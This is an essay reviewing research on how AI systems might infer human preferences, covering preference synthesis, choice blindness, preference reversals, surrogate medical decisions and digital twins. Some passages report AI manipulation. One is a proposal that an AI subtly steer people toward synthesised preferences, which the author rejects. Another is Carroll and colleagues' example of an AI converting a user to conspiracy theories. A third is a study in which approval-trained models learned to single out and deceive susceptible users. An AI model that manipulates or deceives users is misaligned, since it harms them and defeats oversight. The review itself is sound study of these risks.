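Evidence from inside the mind could help show what someone prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. He has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These goals are opposites in this hand, but we could tell them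 apart if we could see which calculation she made. We would still have to know which part of her brain represented the chance of winning.

In 2019, Armstrong proposed a way to construct someone's preferences from this kind of evidence. It starts from *partial preferences*, which exist in a person's mental models and compare situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each has a weight, according to how strongly the person holds it. The proposal then goes roughly as follows:

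1. Collect partial preferences, mostly with short hypothetical questions that don't push the person far from their current state of mind.
2. Group similar ones and extend them to new situations. A fear of mugging might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up by weight. Preferences about bizarre situations count for less, and those that depend on a factual mistake need correcting.
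4. Use *meta-preferences*, such as "I want to be more generous", to raise or lower the weights of other preferences.

Suppose a diner's taste for steak has a weight of 5 and her concern for animals a weight of 4. The total favours steak. She also wishes that she acted on her principles more often. If this meta-preference raises the weight of her concern for animals by 30%, to 5.2, the total favours risotto. If it raises it by only 10%, steak still wins. (The numbers are invented, and choosing real ones would be a large part of the work.)

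Counting these mental models as preferences is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what should count as a preference or a mistake. No observation could establish it, and Armstrong doesn't claim to discover what people truly want. If someone is selfish or bigoted, their synthesised preferences will be too.

### What an objection becomes

In this scheme, the diner's statement "Don't draw conclusions about me from my orders" is evidence of a meta-preference about the synthesis. It could greatly reduce the weight given to her orders, but it doesn't automatically exclude them, because her word isn't decisive. She may also enjoy the assistant guessing correctly, and that preference has a weight too.

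Armstrong recognises that if an AI tells people what they really prefer, almost everyone will be inclined to reject it, partly because they dislike having preferences imposed on them. If every such rejection were a veto, hardly any synthesis of a person's preferences would survive, but if a rejection is only given some weight, the AI can overrule people about their own preferences.

Armstrong suggests involving people in constructing the synthesis so that they have more reason to accept it. He also suggests that, if we were confident the synthesis was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people towards it. This seems like a bad idea, because anyone who found out would have an excellent reason to distrust the AI, and our confidence would depend on the same assumptions they were objecting to.

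### Too many parts?

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), Charlie Steiner likes the general approach but criticises the details. He suspects that Armstrong's proposal has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features by hand, and then large models with few such features did better. Extracting a partial preference and the mental model behind it may also require most of the understanding of people that the proposal is meant to provide.

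Steiner is especially doubtful about meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. This seems right to me. For example, an AI could satisfy the harmless-sounding wish "I want my values to be consistent" by deleting half of someone's values.

In the comments, another reader argued that the real problem is generalisation, which machine learning has to solve anyway. An AI could find every reasonable way to extend a person's judgements to new cases, then ask the person about cases where these extensions disagree. Steiner replied that generalisation covers several different tasks. Predicting more answers of the kind people have already given is easier than working out what they would want in an unfamiliar situation, where their own answers may be poor. Asking about disagreements seems a good way to use people's judgements,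 but it can't improve on them when all the extensions share the same mistake.

### Do language models supply the missing assumptions?

People routinely infer each other's motives and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Language models learn from an enormous number of human judgements about motives, so they may have picked up these assumptions without anyone writing them down.

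There is some evidence that language models can help infer preferences from behaviour. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, describe someone who walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes back to a Chinese one although a Mexican one is open. The natural inference is that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave this ranking a probability of only 1.2%. The probability rose to 48% when GPT-4o instead estimated how likely each move would be under each of 20 hypotheses, and the researchers combined the estimates using Bayes' rule. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the ranking's probability was 0.3%. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a similar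 method for a robot whose human partner is building something from a plan that the robot can't see.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may not need this help, though explicit likelihoods would still be easier to audit.

Models pick up mistaken assumptions from people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found that models, like people, expect others to act rationally, even though this is a poor description of how people choose. An assistant with that expectation may conclude that a daily smoker is happy to smoke. People also differ in how they judge motives. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A language model will learn some mixture of these views, which nobody chose and users can't easily see.

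Schwarzer and colleagues take a more explicit approach, training a system on examples of behaviour whose correct reward function is already known. The system can then learn how behaviour relates to reward, however irrational the behaviour is. It did almost as well as possible on an existing test. But it needs new behaviour to come from the same source as the training examples, and someone has to supply the correct reward functions. This is easy when researchers give a robot a task. For a diner's real preferences, the reward functions would have to come from something like her own considered judgement, and treating that judgement as correct is another normative assumption.

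Researchers can check estimates of preferences more directly when they tell a language model what to value. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) did this and found that the preferences models revealed in simple tasks didn't consistently explain how they played strategic games. Estimating preferences and decision-making errors together gave better predictions, including in other games. This is good evidence for using a joint model, but a model with the signs of both the preferences and the decision-making reversed would have predicted the games equally well.

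So language models seem to supply the missing assumptions without stating them. An assistant could partly fix this by stating its assumptions along with its guess. For the dinner, it could say that it assumes people usually order what they want and that non-vegetarians order meat-free dishes 30% of the time. The diner might then correct the first assumption by replying that her doctor chose both meals.

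## Whether preferences exist before the question is asked

The methods so far assume that the diner already has a preference when the assistant tries to estimate it. But she may never have compared risotto with steak until she saw the menu. Many psychologists think people often *construct* their preferences while they answer, choose or react. If she did, an estimate of which dish she preferred beforehand can't be right or wrong, because she didn't yet prefer either one.

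### Choosing and pricing

Suppose someone can play one of two bets. The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. If people have a settled preference between the bets, they should put a higher price on the one they would rather play.

Preferences often don't exist before the question is asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets, one safe and one a long shot. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. 73% of them asked for more money for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of students never made it. The students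 rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't simply indifferent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In a second experiment, the amount to win affected only people's prices, and the amount to lose affected only their choices.

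In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and gave each answer three times. Eleven still reversed at least some of their preferences, and Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to talk them out of it. One of these students had chosen the safe bet all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy the safe bet back for 400. The student would lose 150 points and own neither bet, and the trader could start again.

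Nine of the eleven changed at least one answer, three of them only after hearing about a scheme like this. The other two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings. The nine may have formed a consistent preference because someone asked them for one, rather than discovering a preference they had all along.

The effect also appears outside student samples. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic report on 44 people who played with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. When players chose the safe bet from an attractive pair, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. The stakes were modest because nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents.

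Some preference reversals could occur because people choose somewhat randomly. Blavatskyy's *Preference reversals and probabilistic choice* shows that fuzzy preferences can produce systematic reversals. But *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* allows for this randomness and still finds that choosing and pricing seem to involve very different mental processes. *Do preference reversals generalise?* finds that making the odds and payoffs realistically vague reduces the effect only slightly.

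However, people were quite consistent within each task. An agent could predict someone's choices from their earlier choices, and the prices they gave from their earlier prices, but it might be wrong if it used one to predict the other. If the assistant will offer the diner a choice of dishes, it should learn from her past choices rather than from what she says she would pay.

### Explaining a choice

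An assistant may not be able to find out what influenced a person's choice by asking them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often don't know. They asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

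In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some of the pairs, such as "ocean–moon", were meant to prompt particular answers later, such as "Tide" when the students were asked to name a detergent. On average, these pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said things like "My mother uses Tide", which may have been true but didn't explain the increase.

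Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. The stocking study is especially unusual because the pairs were identical, so no shopper could have had a good reason to prefer one, and something trivial had to decide the choice. People also don't always favour the item on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which they favoured the middle one.

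*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that the stockings experiment tested whether people knew what had caused their decision process, rather than whether they were aware of the process itself. A shopper could know that she compared the stockings and chose the last pair without knowing why it seemed better.

People are much better at describing what drives their choices when the options differ in ways they care about. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films, each described by nine features, then compared the weight each person's choices implied for each feature with the person's own account. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

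About half the people in the home studies considered only one feature, which is easy to report. But excluding these people lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. People also described their own choices more accurately than did observers who had seen all the choices and were paid for accuracy. They may have invented their priorities during the first few choices and then stuck to them. But they had priorities by the end, and an assistant could have learned a lot by asking about them.

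### Choice blindness

If people don't always know why they chose something, they may not notice when they get something else. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this in 2005 by showing people pairs of faces and asking which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to report 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment.

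Many participants explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson compared the wording of these explanations with explanations of real choices and found very few differences. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone had the preference they are explaining.

Other researchers have replicated this effect, called *choice blindness*, with consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms, as *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes. *Magic on the Menu* describes a version close to the dinner example. Supermarket customers tasted two jams or two teas, picked one, then tasted what they thought was their choice again and explained why they had picked it. The jam jars had an opening at each end, and the experimenters had turned them over, so the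 customers were tasting the jam they had rejected.

But people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 41 people to choose between photographs on a computer, with eight swaps each. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants which pairs had been swapped. Counting these later answers, participants identified 92% of swaps, with few false alarms. The ten people who had said nothing during the experiment identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

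Participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they didn't report the swap. This suggests that they noticed the swaps at the time, rather than working them out afterwards by remembering which pictures they had originally chosen. The result weakens the claim that people are blind to their own choices. It doesn't show that everyone in the 2005 study had noticed the swaps without saying so, because this experiment gave people five seconds to look at each picture and used no card tricks. The practical lesson for an assistant is much the same, because people often let an error pass whether or not they have noticed it.

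### Suggestions that seem to confirm themselves

When a person accepts a suggestion, an assistant can easily treat this as proof that its estimate was right. Suppose the diner has ordered two meat-free dishes, so the assistant gives a 55% probability to "vegetarian". Here are three things that might happen at the next dinner, assuming that a vegetarian would certainly do each of them:

| What the diner does | How often non-vegetarians do it | New probability of "vegetarian" |
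|---|---|---|
| Orders a meat-free dish unprompted | 30% | 80% |
| Accepts a meat-free dish that the assistant suggests | 60% | 67% |
| Says nothing when the assistant calls her vegetarian | 87% | 59% |

The 60% figure is invented, but people presumably order a dish more often when someone recommends it. If an assistant treats an accepted suggestion as an unprompted order, its estimate will rise to 80% when it should be 67%.

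Silence is usually weaker evidence still. The 87% comes from the original experiment with faces, and people probably correct mistakes about their diet more often than mistakes about photographs. If non-vegetarians let only 44% of such mistakes pass, as participants did with swaps in the experiment by Grassi and colleagues, silence would raise the probability to 74%. The assistant therefore needs a rough estimate of how often people speak up before it can learn anything from their silence.

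A suggestion can also change what the person likes. According to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, several studies have found that people like things more after choosing them and less after rejecting them, though others dispute this. If the diner accepts the risotto, she may grow fond of it and order it herself next week. The assistant's estimate that she likes risotto would then be correct, but partly because of its own suggestion. If it had suggested the fish, she might have come to like fish, which would have seemed to confirm an estimate that she liked it.

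An assistant can reduce this problem by recording which orders followed its suggestions and comparing them with what she orders unprompted. It will have little to compare them with if it makes a suggestion at every meal.

### When an agent can change what people want

The problem is worse if an agent gains from changing people's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. They write the reward as

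R_θ(s, a, s′)

where *s* is the current situation, *a* is the agent's action and *s′* is the situation that follows. θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change θ as well as the situation, so the same action may get a different score tomorrow.

In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially dislikes this and scores it at −100. Seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If we count a day without it as zero, five days of conspiracy theories get these totals:

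| Which preferences count | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 5 × (−100) = −500 |
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 |
| Bob's at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 |

An AI will leave Bob alone if it uses his starting preferences, but it will convert him if it uses either of the other rules, and he will be glad it did.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the last two rules resemble existing practice. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time counts what people want at the moment of each click. When people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, they judge it with whatever preferences and beliefs they have by then, so flattery or false confidence may improve the rating.

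Using the starting preferences avoids this but can trap people in them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will try to keep him one, and will convert him back if he loses interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man has always wanted to be a poet but will hate it once he becomes one. An AI that follows his original ambition will keep encouraging him to write while he is miserable.

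Making an AI more short-sighted isn't a reliable solution either. If it looks only two days ahead, it gains nothing by converting Bob, since −100 and +100 cancel out. But a short-sighted recommender may show clickbait that gets people's attention immediately and later loses their trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and each either allows harmful influence or is too cautious. One of the most cautious lets an AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, this rule prevents the AI from acting at all. They also point out that the right answer may depend on facts missing from the scores, since the same scores could describe a harmless change, such as learning to love strawberries.

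Later experiments suggest that this worry applies in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out and behave well with everyone else. Real users may react differently, but average satisfaction scores could easily fail to reveal such behaviour.

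### Preferences built from values

If preferences change with the question and with the agent's own actions, they may be the wrong thing for an AI to aim at. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people's values and reasons are more basic than their preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another. The diner's choice of risotto over steak doesn't show whether she cares about animals, money or her cholesterol, and each reason implies something different about whether she would like the fish.

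One proposal is to model a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as taste, cost and kindness to animals. They then weigh these evaluations against each other, in a way that can depend on the context, and finally act on the result. A diner's values might therefore stay the same while she orders risotto with her vegetarian sister and steak with her colleagues.

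A person may not prefer either of two options and yet not consider them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A single numerical score for each option can't represent this, because one score must be higher or the two must be equal.

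An AI could get around Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. This would rule out the theory that people deliberately choose what they like least, and would explain many mistakes as the result of shortcuts. The assumption seems reasonable, but it is another normative assumption.

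Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a general-purpose assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, rather than maximise the satisfaction of a person's preferences. Such an assistant would be honest about its uncertainty and wouldn't assume that preferences in one context apply in another. In a hard choice, it would help the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would let people's values develop without manipulating them, and it would refuse to help them harm others. Society would have to agree on the details of these standards.

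The assistant would still have to estimate preferences, but they would be only part of what guides it. It could decline to push conspiracy theories on Bob without having to show that declining maximises some combination of his past and future satisfaction.

Someone still has to decide which influences count as manipulation, a question that Carroll and colleagues couldn't settle with their eight rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. This could help someone keep a promise to themselves, but it could also threaten their autonomy by letting an assistant overrule them based on values it has guessed.

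### Which choices each side has in mind

The usual reply is that many preferences are stable enough to predict, whatever their origin. Someone who buys the same coffee every morning may have developed the taste by accident, but a shop can still have the coffee ready. How consistently people answer a repeated question also sets a rough limit on how much of their behaviour can come from preferences they construct on the spot.

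The two sides often discuss different kinds of choices. The classic experiments mostly involve unfamiliar gambles, identical stockings and photographs of strangers, about which people have little reason to have formed a preference beforehand. In the experiment by Grassi and colleagues, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been more confident in their original choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more concerned with major decisions, in which people have strong values but no settled way to trade them off, and with assistants that influence someone's life over many years.

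Many everyday choices lie between these extremes, in that people know the options and have made similar trade-offs many times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that estimating preferences can work well in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning travel, where it is usually clear how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort.

A single dinner can involve both preferences that already exist and preferences that form only when someone asks. A diner who has been vegetarian for ten years had that preference before the assistant made any suggestions, so more evidence should improve its estimate. But she may have no preference between two curries she has never tried. Studying her old orders more closely won't reveal one, and if the assistant asks her, her answer may depend on which curry it mentions last.

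## How accurately one person's choices can be predicted

If some preferences form only when somebody asks, there is a limit to how well anyone can predict them. Researchers estimate this limit by asking people the same questions twice. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave 1,052 American adults the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and the participants repeated their answers 79.5% of the time. A method that matches 75% of their answers is therefore only 4.5 percentage points below the estimated limit.

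However, predictions of someone's choices can be right more often than those choices match each other. Suppose a diner orders curry on 80% of evenings and risotto on the other 20%, at random. Any two of her dinners will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but an assistant that always predicts curry will be right 80% of the time.

### Relatives and partners

The best evidence on how well people predict each other comes from medicine, because relatives often have to decide for a patient who can't. Most American states tell these *surrogates* to choose what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 review of 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients read hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, and said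 whether they would want a particular treatment. Their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted the patient's wishes no more accurately than next of kin did, and surrogates who had discussed those wishes did no better than those who hadn't. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* does list a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which accuracy was 29% higher after a discussion, but *I Wish I Knew* cites research suggesting that these conversations mostly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Perhaps the conversations are too general, since someone who says "no machines" may still want a ventilator for a week.

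Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates know patients' preferences, because nearly everyone gives the same answer to some questions. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke treatment, surrogates predicted whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. They were right about 192 patients (96%), but 195 wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been more accurate. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. The study therefore also reports *kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across four scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

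The dinner example has the same feature. An assistant that assumes nobody is vegetarian is right about 90% of people but wrong about every vegetarian. If it instead waits for two dinners and guesses "vegetarian" only when both orders are meat-free, it is right about 92% of people. Overall accuracy rises by only two percentage points, but the assistant now identifies every vegetarian, while mislabelling 9% of everyone else.

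Couples aren't especially good at predicting each other's tastes in food. *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Todd and Mata) found that partners usually beat chance, but that those in longer relationships were less accurate and more overconfident. According to Science News' *Getting to not know you*, the study compared 38 young couples with 20 older ones, and the gap was largest for food. The sample is small and the two groups grew up decades apart, so we shouldn't conclude that longer relationships make people worse at predicting their partner's tastes. *Accuracy of food preference predictions in couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2019), a later German study of 2,854 people, found that partners predicted likes better than dislikes, and extreme or stereotypical tastes better than moderate or unusual ones. A stereotypical taste, such as liking chocolate, is easy to predict because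 most people share it.

### Predicting treatment from data

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested whether surrogates do better than a crude rule that uses no information about the individual, only what most Americans want. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. It was right 78.5% of the time, about the same as the 78.4% for surrogates facing the same scenarios. These scenarios were easier than average, and the researchers had to decide how the rule should treat vague phrases such as "unlikely" to recover.

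Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version in 2014, the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, values, experiences and choices in hypothetical medical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people as a population prior to estimate what a particular patient would want.

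Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose predicting a patient's preferences from data about that patient instead of data about a population. They would further train a language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, earlier treatment decisions and answers to medical questionnaires. The model, called a P4, would predict which treatments the patient would want, how strongly, and how much say the patient would want their family to have.

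Nobody had finished and tested such a system by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The closest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographics, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. How impressive this is depends on how evenly the participants' preferences were split. If, for example, 65% wanted resuscitation, predicting that everyone did would be right 65% of the time.

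Language models can learn something from a patient's earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on choices between pairs of cancer treatments, made by 50 synthetic patients generated from real patients' answers. With 28 examples per patient, GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of new choices. With five, it predicted 53%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

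Simpler models may learn more than language models do from a few examples of a person's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Small models trained on 20 of one person's choices predicted about 82% of the rest, while language models given the same 20 examples in their prompts improved little or not at all. An assistant that has to predict many choices of the same kind may do better to fit a small model to the person's past choices than to ask a language model what the person is like.

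### When the person can no longer object

An unconscious patient can't reject a suggestion the way someone choosing dinner can. Earp and colleagues begin with the case of a 26-year-old woman who is in a vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept on a feeding tube. A prediction of her preference might help them and relieve them of some of the responsibility.

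One objection to population-based predictors is that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values rather than correlations with their age, race or income (Marchegiani, 2026, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*). Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to answer this objection, since it would draw on what the patient had written and done. Other critics reply that respecting someone means understanding their reasons, which takes a human being who knows them. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what "understanding" means, and that people don't always reach their preferences by reasoning.

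Patients may care who decides as well as what is decided, and this objection is harder to answer. A woman might want her husband to choose for her even if software would guess better. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could predict this preference too. But it would have to analyze her emails to predict whether she objects to anyone drawing conclusions from them. Earp and colleagues would ideally get the patient's permission beforehand, but would accept a surrogate's if necessary.

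There is also no direct way to check the predictions, because the patient may die, and a patient who recovers may have changed. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives' predictions are just as hard to check, so the best available test is to compare all the methods on competent people facing hypothetical scenarios. Those people's answers can change, however. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

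A predictor may be most useful before a person loses the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion from two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that a P4 could draft an advance directive for a healthy person to correct and approve. Shalowitz and colleagues similarly suggest letting people state in advance whether they want a relative or a predictor to decide. Both ideas let people object while they still can. Many people will never record their wishes, however, and for them it seems safer to give the prediction to the family as information than to let it replace the family's judgment.

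### Agents built from interviews

Park and colleagues tried to predict people's answers to a much wider range of questions than medical studies, which usually ask about a few treatments. An AI interviewer talked to each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours, starting with "Tell me the story of your life". The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview, their other survey answers, or both, and asked it to answer as the participant would. They withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

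These are the results from the revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5:

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Personality error (1–5 scale) | Games error (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
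| Own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the survey, predictions from demographics were only about one point more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview closed half the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the participants' own consistency, and using the interview and survey answers together closed two-thirds. This is a good result, and the model still matched 67.1% of answers with a random 80% of each transcript removed.

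The best-known figure from this research is an accuracy of about 85%, which Earp and colleagues cite as a reason to think a P4 is feasible. It comes from an earlier version of the study and is a *normalised* accuracy, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. Normalising makes sense because a model shouldn't be expected to predict people's random changes of mind, but it raises every method's score. On this scale, predictions from the interview and survey answers now score 92%, and giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%.

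None of the simulations predicted people's choices in the games better than the average choice did, and the extra information didn't help. The simulated players' choices were too close to those that would earn them the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not necessarily how they act when money or their reputation is at stake.

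### Digital twins and the average person

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that is given information about one person and answers questions in their place. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built twins of over 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences. On questions the researchers had held back, the twins predicted participants' answers 87% as accurately as the participants reproduced them when asked again.

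For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as whether they would share a particular article. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's own answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%. A model with only the person's demographics averaged 74.6%, a model with no information about the person 73.4%, and random answers 62.9%. The 500 questions therefore added only 0.2 percentage points over demographics.

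Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers on each outcome, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too. The extra detail did help on this measure, raising the average correlation from 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20 with all the information, though both are low.

Predictions can be accurate but correlate poorly with people's actual ratings, because they can be close to every rating without showing how people differ. Here are invented ratings of a risotto, out of 10, by four diners. Accuracy is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale.

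| Invented numbers | Diner A | Diner B | Diner C | Diner D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rating | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 | |
| Prediction: the average rating | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 85% |
| Prediction: a model of each diner | 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 82.5% |
| Own rating two weeks later | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 92.5% |

The average rating is more accurate than the model and reaches 92% of the diners' own consistency. But it is the same for every diner, so it gives no reason to offer the last portion to D rather than to someone else. The model overestimates every diner's rating but ranks all four diners correctly.

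*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models' predictions with the average answer of the other participants in four public datasets. The average answer was more accurate in all four, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. When Ahn, Mao and Lee recalculated the scores for the original digital twins, the twins reached 89% of people's own consistency and the average answer reached 93%.

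To find out what the twins were missing, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular tendency on this question + noise

Rating everything highly is a general tendency, and liking jazz more than most people do, or cilantro less, is a particular one. Participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate these stable tendencies from noise. Of the variation around the average answers, 6% came from general tendencies, 55% from particular ones and 39% from noise.

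Because noise can't be predicted, the most any prediction could explain is 61% of the variation. The twins explained 5%. They recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the particular ones, which account for most of what distinguishes one person's preferences from another's. An ordinary statistical model using the same records explained 15%, which suggests the twins missed some information that was available, although the model had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions.

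*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires. Many of the models it tested gave answers close to the population average or to their own defaults, even when given text the person had written. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

### Which preferences are predictable

Park and colleagues' simulations beat the most common answer by more than 13 points, while the twins did worse than the average. Part of the reason is that Park and colleagues counted only exact matches, and the average scores well when a near miss earns most of the credit. They also used a newer model, though switching to other models didn't help in Peng and colleagues' study.

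The most important difference is probably how closely the information relates to the question. In Park and colleagues' study, the interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Much of the rest came from the person's answers to other questions in the same survey. Ahn and colleagues similarly found that the twins' responses reflected a fair amount about which policies people supported, presumably because the twins' records included party and ideology, but almost nothing about people's particular answers to other questions.

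Peng and colleagues found lower correlations than usual between digital twins' answers and people's own answers on political questions, and on questions where one answer looks more respectable than another. Correlations were higher for personality, thinking skills and attitudes to technology. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues found that combining interviews and surveys narrowed most of these gaps, so predictions for less typical people may be less accurate partly because they are based on too little information.

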